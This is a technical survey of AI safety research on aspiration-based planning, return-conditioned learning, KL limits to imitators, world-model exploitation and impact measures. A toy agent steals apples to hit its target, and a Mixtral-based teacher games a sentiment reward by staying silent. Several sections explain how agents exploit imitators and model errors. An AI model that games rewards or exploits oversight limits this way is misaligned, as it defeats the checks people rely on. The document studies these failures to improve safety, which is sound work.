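The bound fails because it assumes that an action taken in the same recorded situation is equally bad whoever takes it. Here the travellers' choice depended on something unrecorded that also determined how bad the action was. Recording the sign would solve the problem, but only a designer who already knew that permission mattered would think to do so. The designer therefore still needs some understanding of the norms when using the data rule.

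### How often the target has to occur

Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, prove a limit on how far a model can fall short of the return it is told to reach. The theorem has three conditions:

- **Return coverage.** From every starting situation, at least a share $\alpha$ of the recorded trajectories has the requested return.
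- **Near-determinism.** At every step, the reward and the next situation differ from what some fixed rule predicts with probability at most $\varepsilon$.
- **Consistency.** After each step, the request falls by exactly the reward received, as it does in a Decision Transformer.

Assume also that rewards lie between 0 and 1, that episodes last $H$ steps, and that the network has unlimited data and fits it perfectly. Then

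$$\text{requested return}-\text{expected return}\;\le\;\varepsilon\left(\frac{1}{\alpha}+2\right)H^2.$$

The bound by Bai and colleagues for return and cost has the same form. In a deterministic environment, $\varepsilon$ is zero and the model gets at least the return the user requested, however rare that return is in the data, as long as it occurs at all. Rarity weakens the guarantee only when outcomes also depend on chance.

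In the errand example, six apples count as a reward of 1. The market is closed one day in ten, so $\varepsilon=0.1$. The original log gives $\alpha=0.905$, and an errand takes two steps. With these values, the theorem limits the shortfall to 1.24, or about 7.5 apples. The true shortfall is 0.28 apples, which is within the limit, but the request was for only three apples, so the theorem guarantees nothing here. It also covers only shortfalls, and someone who asks for three apples may not want six.

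One of the counterexamples shows that the user can't always repair the problem with a better request. There are two actions. The good one pays 1 with probability $1-\varepsilon$ and otherwise nothing, while the bad one pays 1 with probability $\varepsilon$. The people in the data took the good action only a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the time. For a request of 1, Bayes' rule gives

$$p(\text{good}\mid 1)=\frac{\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)}{\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)+(1-\varepsilon)\varepsilon}=\frac12.$$

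With $\varepsilon=0.1$, the model's average return is 0.5, while always taking the good action would average 0.9. Conditioning the model on 0, the only other return in the data, makes it take the good action only about 1% of the time. Making the environment more predictable doesn't help, because the good action becomes rarer in the data at the same rate. If only a few demonstrators were careful, the model can therefore end up imitating the lucky successes of the others.

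High returns can be almost absent from the data even when only the recorded behaviour is random, as in another example by Brandfonbrener and colleagues. The first choice leads to one of two branches, each taken equally often in the data. The probability of collecting a total of $k$ is proportional to $0.1^k$ on the better branch and $0.25^k$ on the worse one. Only the better branch offers returns above $H/2$, but the chance that a recorded trajectory has such a return is at most $10^{-H/2}$, or one in ten billion for $H = 20$ steps.

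This is a decisive problem for someone who wants the highest return, but someone who wants a total of 3 can get it from either branch, and the training data determine which one the model takes. A model asked for 3 takes the worse branch 94% of the time, because the recorded behaviour reached 3 more easily there. If the better branch were also the safe one, the safe branch's share would have fallen from 50% to 6%. The same effect raised theft in the errand from 5% to 5.52%, and it compounds on longer tasks.

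Finite data adds another error term. It grows as $1/\alpha$ and shrinks with the fourth root of the number of trajectories, so halving it takes 16 times as much data.

### Separating choice from luck

A model could avoid part of this trouble if its label described what the demonstrators chose but not what happened to them by chance. *Dichotomy of Control* (Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues, 2022) therefore replaces the return label with a learned summary $z$ of how the rest of the trajectory went. The policy imitates the recorded actions given $z$. Training penalizes $z$ for carrying information about the next reward or state beyond what the history and current action provide. In use, a program draws many values of $z$, estimates the expected return of each, and gives the policy the one with the highest estimate. Yang and colleagues prove that such a policy achieves, on average, the return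 that its label implies.

In the errand, $z$ could record that a traveller chose the market but not whether the market was open. All 950 market trips would then have a value of 2.7 apples, and the orchard trips would have a value of 3. A program that picks the $z$ with the highest value, or the one closest to three apples, would send the agent to the orchard every time. Removing luck from the label in this way makes the return reliable, but it also raises theft from 5.5% to 100%.

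But $z$ at least separates the two behaviours. Paster and colleagues proposed grouping trajectories and conditioning on each group's average return. Yang and colleagues object that one policy may then cover two very different behaviours with the same return. If each behaviour has its own $z$, a designer could use a secondary criterion to choose between them.

Return-conditioned models generally can't stitch trajectories, meaning join the good start of one to the good end of another. In *How to Provably Improve Return Conditioned Supervised Learning?*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025) address this by dropping the consistency condition. At every step, their method ignores what remains of the original target return and uses the highest return that any recorded trajectory achieved from the current state. They prove that the resulting policy does at least as well as one that follows any consistent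 target.

The improvement suits users who want high returns, since the method no longer stops at a target return. It also seems to need an environment with little randomness, because always aiming for the highest recorded return favours gambles.

### Whether models deliver the return they are asked for

These theorems assume a network that fits its data perfectly. *Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number* tests trained networks on nine D4RL datasets, which record three simulated robots (Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker2d) at several levels of skill. The researchers requested returns from the lowest to the highest in steps of 100 and ran 30 episodes for each request. They calculated the root-mean-square difference between the requested and achieved scores, on a scale where an expert scores 100.

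The table compares Decision Transformer, four of its later variants and Q-ALIGN DT, which the paper proposes. The last column is the sum of each model's nine scores when the aim was a high return.

| Model | Mean error | Error on HalfCheetah, medium data | Total of high scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision Transformer | 21.4 | 29.2 | 685 |
| DC | 17.9 | 28.9 | 740 |
| RADT | 18.6 | 25.2 | not reported |
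| QT | 34.2 | 28.1 | 809 |
| QCS | 32.8 | 28.9 | 812 |
| Q-ALIGN DT | 9.0 | 12.4 | 857 |

If the requests were spread evenly from 0 to 100, a model that ignored them and always scored 50 would have an error of about 29. Decision Transformer does no better than that on the medium HalfCheetah data. QT and QCS do worse on average. They use value estimates to push the model towards high returns whatever the user requested, so they are among the best models for reaching a high score but among the worst for reaching a moderate one.

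Q-ALIGN DT also trains a value estimate but uses it differently. Training shifts the requested return up or down and penalizes the model if the estimated value of its action moves in the opposite direction. Q-ALIGN DT had the lowest error on seven of the nine datasets, and RADT did better on the other two, both from Hopper.

In one test, errors at low targets grew when the value estimate was learned only from behaviour close to the data. The researchers suspect this is because many different behaviours lead to a low return and have similar estimated values. This is a particular problem for the data rule, since an agent with a modest target works in this range.

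*Double Check My Desired Return* (Pei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) takes a similar approach with a model called Doctor. At each step, Doctor generates actions for many returns near the target, estimates each action's value and takes the one whose value is closest to the target. Selecting actions by estimated value lowered the average error from 28.6 to 12.0 on medium Walker2d data and from 26.2 to 16.2 on HalfCheetah, but only from 12.9 to 10.4 on Hopper.

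They also deleted the trajectories with the highest returns to test targets that were rare or missing in the data. Decision Transformer matched the target return only where the data contained many similar returns. Doctor's returns were closer to the target than Decision Transformer's where similar returns were sparse, and for targets somewhat above the highest return left in the data.

Doctor also matched low targets less closely. In a small maze, requests for 80, 40 and 10 led to returns of 80.16, 46.85 and 37.80. The reward in this maze is positive everywhere and grows as the agent nears the goal, so a return of 10 may have been hard or impossible to get. A planner would have calculated the feasibility interval, which shows whether a target can be reached, but a return-conditioned model accepts any number.

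### Which behaviour the models choose

All these errors measure only the return a model reached, not which of several behaviours with that return it chose. On the errand, a model could have zero error by stealing every time.

The closest evidence comes from EpiCare, a medical simulation in which Pei and colleagues counted adverse events as well as returns. The training data came from a simulated clinician who avoids high-risk treatments. With a target of 0.4 times the highest return in the data, Doctor had 52% fewer adverse events and a 22% higher return than plain imitation. With a target of 0.8 times that return, it had 40% fewer adverse events and a 65% higher return. Decision Transformer barely responded to the change in target.

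This is encouraging because a moderate target led to more cautious treatment. But both the returns and the adverse events differed, so the comparison doesn't isolate how a model chooses among policies with the same return. The patients were also simulated.

Other experiments measure which behaviours a model chooses when it is not conditioned on a return. *Behavior Transformers* (2022) compares how often a model and its demonstrators turn left or right at a simulated junction, or push one block before another. The model reproduced all the demonstrated options in these two tasks, though not always at the demonstrated rates. *From Play to Policy* (2022) points out that Decision Transformer and a related method implicitly assume a single behaviour for each outcome, and finds that a network able to represent several behaviours does better when an outcome can be reached in several ways. *The Quality-Diversity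 Transformer* (2023) avoids the issue by requiring the user to specify the behaviour.

No published experiment seems to combine the two measurements by holding the return fixed and counting how often a return-conditioned model picks each behaviour. An easy way to do this would be to train a network on the errand log, ask it for three apples and check whether it steals them in about 5.52% of runs. Until someone runs that experiment, the claim that a trained model chooses among successful behaviours at the rates in its data rests on the mathematics of its training and on evidence from other kinds of models.

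### Staying close to a learned imitator

Designers often use the data more loosely. They train an imitator on it, then limit how far a reward-seeking agent can depart from that imitator. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that this protection can fail even when the demonstrators are entirely trustworthy.

The first problem is that two small KL divergences don't guarantee that a third is small. Suppose no traveller ever steals, but the imitator gives theft a probability of 1 in 1,000 because a finite log of trips can't rule it out. The travellers' divergence from the imitator is only 0.001. An agent that copies the imitator has zero divergence from it but infinite divergence from the travellers, because it sometimes does what they never do. An agent that steals on every trip has a divergence of only $\log 1000$, or 6.9, from the imitator.

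Their main theorem concerns an ideal imitator that considers every program that could have produced the demonstrations and gives shorter programs more weight. Let $U$ be the agent's measure of success and $E$ an event that has never happened before. Once $E$ happens, some policy achieves nearly the highest possible value of $U$ while its divergence from the imitator, in bits, is at most roughly

$$K(U)+K(E)+K(v\,\xi)+d.$$

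As before, $K$ is the length of the shortest program that computes something. The policy has to exceed the value $v$, $\xi$ is the probability the imitator gave to the history so far, and $d$ is a small constant.

Any program that predicts the demonstrators well can be extended by a few lines so that it predicts the same actions until $E$ and a search for high $U$ afterwards. Both programs make identical predictions before $E$, so data from before $E$ cannot favour either one. The longer program gets less weight only because of its extra length. The imitator must therefore give some probability to the demonstrators becoming single-minded maximizers after $E$, and a reward-seeking agent can exploit that probability. Ebtekar and Cohen's proof uses the same uncertainty about new events to make an agent cautious.

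More data helps very slowly. Simple events that have never happened become scarcer as the history grows, but the complexity of the simplest one remaining grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. Limiting total variation distance instead would do no better. Cohen and colleagues show that under such a limit, the only actions that become more likely are those that maximize reward, even when the base policy is perfect.

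In their experiment, the language model Mixtral played both a teacher and a student. The teacher was trained by reinforcement learning to make the student's replies sound positive, as judged by a second model. Its total divergence from the original Mixtral over the conversation was limited to either 10 or 20. The teacher learned to say nothing, because the student then said nothing either, and an empty reply earned a neutral score of 0.5. At the higher limit, it also switched from double to single line spacing, which fit more empty replies into the conversation.

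Most of the divergence came at the start. Once the conversation had fallen silent, Mixtral predicted more silence, so staying silent added almost no divergence. A limit of 10 lets an agent always do something that the imitator does once in 22,000 conversations ($e^{10}\approx 22{,}026$), and Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 recorded teachers would answer a shy student with repeated silence. When another language model compared pairs of transcripts, it preferred the original Mixtral 85% of the time against the agent with the lower limit and 89% against the one with the higher limit.

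The experiment supports only part of the theory. Mixtral isn't an ideal imitator. The theorem would also predict behaviour that is simple because it earns a high reward, but silence is simple for other reasons. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge both points, and the peer-reviewed version (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) keeps the negative result.

Defenders of the data rule can attribute the danger to the reward-seeking agent, which seems right when the target return is common but not when it is rare. A return-conditioned model samples from its imitator instead of searching it for loopholes, and a modest target removes the pressure towards near-maximal reward. However, asking for a rare return is itself a strong search, because it selects for whatever behaviour reaches that return. Suppose the imitator assigns a probability of 1 in 1,000 to a harmful behaviour that no demonstrator ever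 showed, and that this behaviour always reaches the target. If trips without the behaviour reach the target nine times in ten, a model conditioned on the target shows the behaviour on about 0.1% of trips. If they reach it once in 10,000, the model shows the behaviour on 91% of trips.

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen et al., 2021) proposes an imitator that gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible model of the demonstrator gives it. The remaining probability is the chance that the imitator asks a person for help. The paper proves that, with high probability, the true demonstrator stays among the plausible models forever. The imitator then never makes an action more likely than the demonstrator does, and gives zero probability to anything the demonstrator never does. It also asks for help less and less often.

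Nobody yet knows how to compute such an imitator in practice. Taking the lowest value across several trained networks might approximate one, but Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to recommend this where a catastrophe could happen, because every network might miss the same possibility. The method also works only if the demonstrators never do the harmful thing, so it would not stop a model of the original travellers from stealing.

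### Training on the model's own output

Marks considered training a model on its own trajectories, which lets small biases in the selection accumulate. Suppose the model told to get three apples makes 1,000 trips, a new model trains on these trips instead of the original log, and the process repeats each round. Stealing from the orchard always yields three apples, while going to the market does so nine times in ten, so every round multiplies the odds of theft by 10/9. Theft makes up 5% of the original log, 13% after ten rounds and just over half after 28. The average number of apples rises only from 2.72 to 2.74 in the first ten rounds, so someone watching the return would hardly notice the change.

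Marks proposed drawing a fixed share of the training data, such as half, from the original human records. If half of every new log consists of the travellers' own trips, the model's theft rate levels off at 6.2%. The remedy works well here because the filter is mild. If the market were open only one day in three, each round would triple the odds of theft before the human records reduced them, and the theft rate would settle at 58%.

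He also hoped that new behaviours would become common slowly enough for people to notice them and give negative feedback. In the errand the drift is slow, but only someone who checks where the apples came from could give that feedback.

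## Whether the world model and the criterion can be trusted

A planner relies on a world model and a criterion rather than on the habits of the travellers in a log, and an error in the model or the criterion can send it to the orchard. Some of these errors can't be detected from the number of apples.

### The errand with a wrong world model

Suppose the model treats the market as always open. Buying three apples then seems to meet the target exactly, so the agent always buys three and averages only 2.7.

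Underestimating the market does more damage. Let $m$ be the model's probability that the market is open, while the true probability is still 0.9. An agent that goes to the market buys six apples with the probability $r$ that solves $m(3+3r)=3$. For any $m$ from 0.5 to 1, its true average is therefore

$$0.9\,(3+3r)=\frac{2.7}{m}.$$

At $m=0.5$, the agent calculates that the market can yield between 1.5 and 3 apples on average, which is too pessimistic. Its target is modest but is at the top of that range, so the agent acts as a maximizer. It buys six apples on every open day and averages 5.4, the most anyone can get.

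An agent that subtracts rewards from its target, as a Decision Transformer does, would average 2.7 apples at the market for any value of $m$. Rescaling gets closer to three apples than this only if $m$ is between about 0.82 and 1.

These errors are at least easy to notice. A single closed day refutes a model in which the market never closes, and anyone who counts the apples will see 5.4 instead of 3. But if the probabilities are right and the model leaves out the neighbour's trees, a criterion that counts missing fruit gives the market and the orchard the same score of zero. An agent that breaks the tie at random steals half the time, and one that chooses the lower variance always steals. Both average exactly three apples, and nothing they observe contradicts the model, because it makes no predictions about the trees.

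Omissions like this have hurt people. *RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) cites a robotaxi whose software did not represent a pedestrian trapped underneath it. The car kept driving and dragged the person.

### How a search finds the model's errors

A planner that compares many plans is likely to pick one whose loss the model underestimates. For example, a planner might compare 200 plans that all meet the target. Half are familiar and have a true loss of 1, which the model predicts accurately. The other half are unfamiliar and have a true loss of 3, and the model's predictions for them have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1.

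Each unfamiliar plan has only a 2.3% chance of a predicted loss below 1. But there are 100 of them, so an agent that takes the lowest prediction picks an unfamiliar plan 90% of the time. A soft minimum with $\beta=1$ picks one about 18% of the time, compared with 12% if every prediction were correct. This is a good argument for the soft minimum, since the model's mistakes affect the agent's choices less when it doesn't always take the lowest prediction.

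Researchers call this problem model exploitation. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines a model as exploitable if it ranks one policy above another when the true ranking is the reverse. The main theorem covers any set of policies that contains an open subset, which means it includes every sufficiently small variation of some policy. On such a set, a wrong model must rank all the policies correctly, rate them all as equal, or reverse the true ranking of some pair.

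The proof uses small changes to a policy. If a change improves the expected return under one model and worsens it under the other, the policies before and after the change are a misranked pair. If no policy has such a change, the ranking of policies must be the same under both models.

This theorem still applies when the target is modest. The policies that average between 2.9 and 3.1 apples contain an open subset, and a loss such as missing fruit adds up over steps just as a reward does. A planner that uses a wrong model to rank these policies by missing fruit can therefore misrank some of them. If the model leaves out the trees, it predicts the same loss for all of them. The theorem doesn't cover variance or entropy, which are not sums of rewards.

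Small reversals may not matter, so the paper also bounds their size. Let rewards lie between 0 and 1, and let $\delta$ be the largest error in the model's probabilities for any single step, measured by total variation distance. If the discount factor makes the agent look about $H$ steps ahead, the two models cannot rank a pair of policies in opposite orders with a gap of more than roughly $H^2\delta$ under both. With $\delta=0.001$, the bound is 0.1 for 10 steps and 10 for 100 steps.

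This bound depends on the model's *worst* error over all situations and actions, while developers usually measure its average error on recorded data, which can be very different. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* cites experiments by Lambert and colleagues in which a model's fit to the data correlated at only 0.07 with the reward from planning with it, on the running task HalfCheetah. They could also alter a model so that it fitted the data equally well but planning with it earned half the return.

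### Exploitation in trained agents

*Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2025) studies the problem using DreamerV3, an agent that learns a world model and then trains its policy entirely on imagined experience. On 31 robot and game tasks, the paper compares an agent that collected its own data with agents that learned from the first agent's records.

The agents that learned from records generally did worse, even though they had the same data. In a small maze, only the agent that collected its own data reached the goal. The places on its route had a median of 650 visits in the records, compared with 55 and 37 for the other two agents. According to the researchers, an agent exploits errors in its world model. If it can act, it then finds that the predicted reward isn't there and corrects the model. Without this feedback, it drifts into unfamiliar situations,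 where its model is even worse.

Their explanation fits the data but is incomplete. When they gave an offline agent the same world model as the active agent throughout training, the offline agent still did worse, though by varying amounts. The policy itself must therefore contribute to the problem.

Other experiments showed little exploitation. In *Dream-MPC* (2026), predicted and actual returns differed only slightly on a task in which a two-link pendulum swings upright. The paper suggests the gap was small because the agent planned only a short way ahead and replanned at every step. The check covered one task, with three trained models and ten episodes each.

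*Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) compared several ways of searching for a plan. Every planner overestimated its return by about 2, and slightly more over longer horizons. The paper attributes this to how it estimated later rewards. It found no evidence that combining gradient-based search with random sampling led to more exploitation than sampling alone.

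A constant overestimate of this kind doesn't harm a maximizer, because it doesn't change which plan looks best. But an aspiration-based planner would fall short of its target by the full amount of the overestimate. These experiments are therefore less reassuring about planners with a target than about the maximizers tested.

Researchers also dispute how much of the trouble comes from the world model. In *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024) replaced the learned model with the true one and changed nothing else. The agents failed completely on most tasks, though they should have improved if model errors were the problem.

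Sims and colleagues trace the failure to shortened rollouts. To stop errors from building up, developers let agents imagine only a few steps from a recorded situation and use a learned estimate for the value of everything afterwards. Some situations can only occur at the last imagined step, so training never corrects their estimated values. The agent then seeks out the situations whose values happen to be too high. The estimates eventually grew so large that only rewards of about 100 million could have explained them, while the rewards in the imagined data stayed below 10.

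In *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025) found the same effect with learned models. Their agent usually did best when it could simulate hundreds of steps, stopping only where the model became unusually uncertain. When they made it stop much earlier, its score fell to almost zero on 16 datasets.

The basic aspiration-based planner avoids this failure because it calculates to the end of the episode. In larger tasks it would probably have to stop early and use learned estimates of the feasibility interval, and the same errors could then appear at both ends.

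### Penalizing uncertain predictions

The standard remedy for model exploitation is to discourage the agent from relying on predictions that the data do not support well. A developer typically trains several models on the same records and measures how much they disagree. If $U(s,a)$ is the disagreement about action $a$ in situation $s$, the agent receives

$$\tilde r(s,a)=r(s,a)-\lambda\,U(s,a),$$

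where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. A method called MOPO works this way. *Beyond Conservatism* (2026) groups it with MOReL, which discourages an agent from entering uncertain regions at all, and COMBO, which also makes the agent's learning more conservative.

A planner can add the same penalty to its loss. In the example with 200 plans, adding two standard deviations to the predicted loss of every unfamiliar plan reduces the chance of picking one from 90% to 0.3%.

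But the penalty also discourages unfamiliar actions that are good. Ni and colleagues illustrate this with two levers, one of which is missing from the data. A strongly penalized agent always pulls the familiar lever, even when the other gives more reward. Their agent has no penalty, so it tries the unknown lever briefly and then settles on the better one.

They also added penalties of different strengths to their agent on larger tasks. Higher scores are better, and the number of datasets in each group is in brackets.

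| Penalty strength | D4RL robot locomotion (12) | NeoRL robot locomotion (9) | Adroit object handling (3) | AntMaze navigation (4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.1 | 64.7 | 42.2 | 43.2 |
| 0.04 | 79.8 | 61.5 | 33.7 | 5.0 |
| 0.2 | 80.4 | 59.8 | 34.2 | 3.2 |
| 1 | 73.1 | 58.3 | 38.1 | 4.2 |
| 5 | 57.4 | 42.5 | 34.1 | 12.0 |

A penalty helped much more on some datasets than the averages suggest. On one Hopper dataset, it raised the score from 54.2 to 105.8. The comparison also somewhat favours the version without a penalty, because Ni and colleagues had tuned the other settings for that version. They did this by measuring performance in the real environment, which a designer may not be able to do safely. The best methods with built-in caution still had higher average scores than theirs on all four benchmarks.

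In the errand, the penalty for uncertainty can make theft more attractive, because the planner's choice again depends on what the log contains. The log has no purchase of six apples, which the honest plan needs on 10% of trips. If each such purchase has a penalty of $u$, the honest plan has an expected penalty of $0.1u$, while the well-documented route to the orchard has almost none. A criterion that counts three missing fruits per theft still favours the market until $u$ exceeds about 30. But if nothing else separates the two plans, even a tiny penalty favours theft.

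Dima and colleagues suggest that an agent with an imperfect model might instead favour actions it can learn from. This would encourage it to try buying six apples, but could equally encourage it to explore an orchard nobody had raided before.

Several recent methods are meant to be less crude than a fixed penalty. *Model-based Offline RL via Robust Value-Aware Model Learning* (2026) trains the model to predict outcomes close to the worst in an adjustable range. In *Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Sampling*, Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that too much pessimism prevents agents from generalizing, so their method keeps a probability distribution over possible models and updates it along with the policy.

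The model can also be repaired. Chen, Shi and colleagues restored the performance of an agent trained on records by letting it collect new data equal to 6% of its original dataset. Instead of collecting new experience, Bhamidipaty and colleagues ask a labeller which of two imagined sequences is more *realistic*. The labeller judges realism rather than success because preferring success might reward an agent for walking through a wall. RENEW concentrates these comparisons on situations where the model is most uncertain.

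In 10-by-10 mazes, 1,600 comparisons raised the share of correct predictions from 87.6% to 97.2%, while the same number at random places raised it to 93.2%. However, a program that knew the true maze supplied the labels, and the researchers did not measure how an agent behaved when it planned with the predictions. Human labellers might also miss the errand's worst omission, the neighbour's trees, because a picture of the market and the kitchen can look realistic without them.

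### A week of harvesting apples

Even with a perfect world model, a sensible-looking criterion can produce strange behaviour. Heitzig shows this with an agent that must come home with 14 apples after a week and can harvest or eat up to six on any day. The world is deterministic, and harvesting two apples a day would meet the target.

His first criterion is meant to keep the agent's aspiration away from the extremes of what is feasible. After harvesting $a$ apples on the first day, the agent could end up with a total anywhere from $a-36$ to $a+36$. The middle of this range is $a$, which is closest to the target of 14 when the agent harvests as many as it can. It therefore takes six apples on the first day and, by the same reasoning, six on the second. It takes the last two it needs on the third day and rests for the remainder of the week.

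The second criterion penalizes large daily harvests directly. The agent now does nothing for the first four days, because it can still reach 14 later. On the fifth day it has to start, so it takes two apples, and then it takes six on each of the last two days.

| Criterion | Harvest from day 1 to day 7 | Sum of squared harvests |
|---|---|---|
| Aspiration near the middle of the range | 6, 6, 2, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 76 |
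| Small harvest today | 0, 0, 0, 0, 2, 6, 6 | 76 |
| Both added together | 6, 4, 2, 1, then one more | 58 |
| Equal harvests | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 28 |

Adding the two criteria together helps only a little. If $e$ apples are still missing, the agent minimizes $(e-a)^2+a^2$, so each day it picks half of the missing apples, up to the limit of six. After four days it has 13 apples, and it picks the last one at random on one of the remaining days.

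Heitzig argues that these criteria fail because they account for only one step ahead, and the table supports this. An agent that minimized the sum of squared harvests over the *whole week* would take two apples a day. The second criterion uses the same quantity but leaves out how much work remains for later.

He proposes farsighted criteria such as the disordering potential and the terminal-state distance, but neither would solve his own example. The example has 13 possible actions a day and no randomness, so the disordering potential depends only on how many days are left and is the same for every action. If the terminal-state distance measures only where the apples end up, it is also the same for every plan that brings home exactly 14 apples. A useful criterion has to measure the right thing as well as look ahead, so the designer here must already know that bursts of harvesting are bad.

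### Experiments with impact measures

Impact measures have a longer experimental history than aspiration-based planners. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018), Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues separate two choices that such a measure involves. One is the baseline, the state of the world with which the measure compares the present. The other is how it measures the difference. Their own measure, relative reachability, asks how much harder it has become to reach each possible state than it would have been from the baseline:

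$$d(s,b)=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{x\in S}\max\bigl(R(b,x)-R(s,x),\,0\bigr).$$

Here $b$ is the baseline, $S$ is the set of all states, and $R(s,x)$ measures how easily the agent can get from $s$ to $x$.

In their small grid worlds, the choice of baseline created bad incentives. If an agent compares the world with its starting state, it may try to stop people from changing anything. If it compares the world with what would have happened had it done nothing, it may undo its own good work. In one task, the agent earns a reward for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt. Since the vase would have broken without the agent, the intact vase counts as a side effect, and the agent can reduce its penalty by putting the vase back on the belt. The researchers call this offsetting, and they avoided it by comparing each action only with doing nothing at that moment.

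Heitzig's terminal-state distance, which uses the starting state as its baseline, can also encourage offsetting. In the errand log, apples count when the traveller buys them. An agent with time for one more step could buy three apples and then return them for a refund, ending with a return of 3 and a distance of zero. Counting only the apples in the kitchen at the end would prevent this. But if the neighbour were going to pick ten of his own apples in the meantime, the agent could still reduce the distance by stopping him.

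Some offsetting is desirable. An agent that opens the neighbour's gate should close it again, even if comparing its action with doing nothing at that moment gives it no reason to. Distinguishing the gate case from the vase case requires knowing which effects people want to keep.

Attainable utility preservation, a related approach by Alexander Turner, measures how much an action changes the agent's ability to pursue other goals. For $N$ auxiliary goals with estimated values $Q_i$, the penalty on action $a$ in state $s$ is proportional to

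$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl|Q_i(s,a)-Q_i(s,\varnothing)\bigr|,$$

where $\varnothing$ means doing nothing. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, tested it in SafeLife, a set of puzzle worlds based on Conway's Game of Life in which a careless move can destroy patterns that have nothing to do with the task. A single randomly generated auxiliary goal was enough for the agent to avoid many side effects while still completing its task, at a modest cost.

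That result is encouraging because nobody had to list the patterns worth protecting. But it doesn't show that a random goal would protect a neighbour's fruit while allowing an honest purchase.

In *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020), Krakovna and colleagues next tried rewarding an agent for staying able to perform possible future tasks. This again gave it a reason to interfere with other people, whose actions might make those tasks impossible. They therefore ignored any future task that would have become impossible under a default policy anyway. They proved that, in deterministic environments, this removes the incentive to interfere, and in grid worlds it prevented side effects better than a penalty on irreversible actions. The agents in all these experiments maximized reward with an added penalty or bonus, so none of the experiments tested how an impact measure works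 when an agent only has to choose among policies that meet a target.

### The difficulty of minimizing variance

Using variance as the criterion avoids disputes about baselines, but the best policy can be hard to compute. *Mean-Variance Optimization in Markov Decision Processes* (Mannor and Tsitsiklis, 2011) proves that finding the policy with the highest average return under a limit on variance is NP-hard, so no known polynomial-time algorithm solves every case.

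A simple case shows where the difficulty comes from. A merchant offers baskets one at a time, each with a known but different number of apples, and the agent can take each one whole or leave it. To average $K$ apples with no variance, the agent must get exactly $K$ on every trip, so it has to find baskets whose contents add up to $K$. This is the subset-sum problem, which is NP-hard. Without the variance requirement, an average of $K$ is easy to achieve, since the agent can toss a weighted coin to decide whether to take every basket or none.

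Mannor and Tsitsiklis also give algorithms that work well when there are few possible totals. With baskets, an agent can keep a list of the totals it could have reached so far. This is practical for a few hundred apples but not for 20-digit amounts.

The hardness result concerns the *best* policy, but a planner with a soft minimum only has to distinguish better options from worse ones. Dima and colleagues' recursive formula does this for a policy the planner has already specified. But the policy depends on the current aspiration as well as the state, and the aspiration can depend on everything that has happened so far. So in a highly random environment, the planner may have to calculate the variance separately for a number of cases that grows exponentially with the episode's length.

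### Learning what is feasible

Very few realistic tasks come with a finished world model. Small examples from Heitzig's internship project help explain why the project's agents, which learned from experience, did poorly on anything harder than bandit problems.

The simplest approach gave the agent a fixed level of ambition $\lambda$. At every step it aimed for a value a fraction $\lambda$ of the way from the worst action's value to the best action's. In bandit problems the average return rose in proportion to $\lambda$, so a user could choose $\lambda$ sensibly. But in a small world where the first choice affected what was available later, the return was $20\lambda^2$, so an agent with half the maximum ambition got a quarter of the maximum return. A user would need to know this relationship already to choose the right $\lambda$ for a given target.

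The second approach set a target and subtracted each reward from it. In one example, an agent with a target of 10 receives either 15 or 1 on its first step, with equal probability. If it receives 15, it would have to lose 5 afterwards to hit the target, but it can't. If it receives 1, it collects the other 9. It therefore averages 12.5 instead of 10.

Rescaling solves this problem in theory, but the agent's estimates of the feasible range affect its actions, and its actions determine the data that change those estimates. The agents that overshot because they underestimated the available reward made the same error as the agent in the errand with $m=0.5$.

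Learning the two ends of the range separately, from policies with low and high ambition, made training more stable. The project's untested explanation for the remaining failure, in the empty grid room, is that the unambitious policy lingered in a corner while the ambitious one headed for the exit. Neither would then have good estimates for the places an agent with an intermediate target passes through. If this is right, data on successful maximizers would not be enough to train a planner that has to stop short of the maximum.

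### What a verified world model would take

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) sets out three components that would be needed to replace trust in such a system with proof. These are a world model that describes how the system affects its surroundings, a safety specification that defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves the system meets the specification within the model. Dima and colleagues compare their aspiration sets to a safety specification and present their theorem as a guarantee of this kind.

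For the planner, proving what a plan achieves under the world model is easier than showing that the model is right. In the errand, it takes a few lines to prove that the honest plan averages three apples if the market is open with probability 0.9. But the 0.9 is an estimate from a log with 855 open days out of 950, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.881 to 0.919. The honest plan averages $\tfrac{10}{3}$ apples times this probability, so a careful guarantee would be an average between 2.94 and 3.06 apples, assuming that the market opens as often in future as it did in the log.

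No similar calculation can bound something the model leaves out. Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much trust they deserve. At the weak end, a system has no explicit model or only a learned simulator. Stronger versions use models that human experts have fully audited, or even models proved to be sound simplifications of the laws of physics. An expert who audited the errand's model could notice that the neighbour's trees were missing. A proof about physics could show where each apple goes, but not whether the neighbour had agreed to part with it. People would have to write that requirement into the specification.

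*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) explores an approach that considers many possible explanations of the data instead of depending on one correct model. The system looks for a cautious explanation that is still plausible and uses it to estimate an upper limit on the probability that an action causes harm. A program can block the action if that limit is too high.

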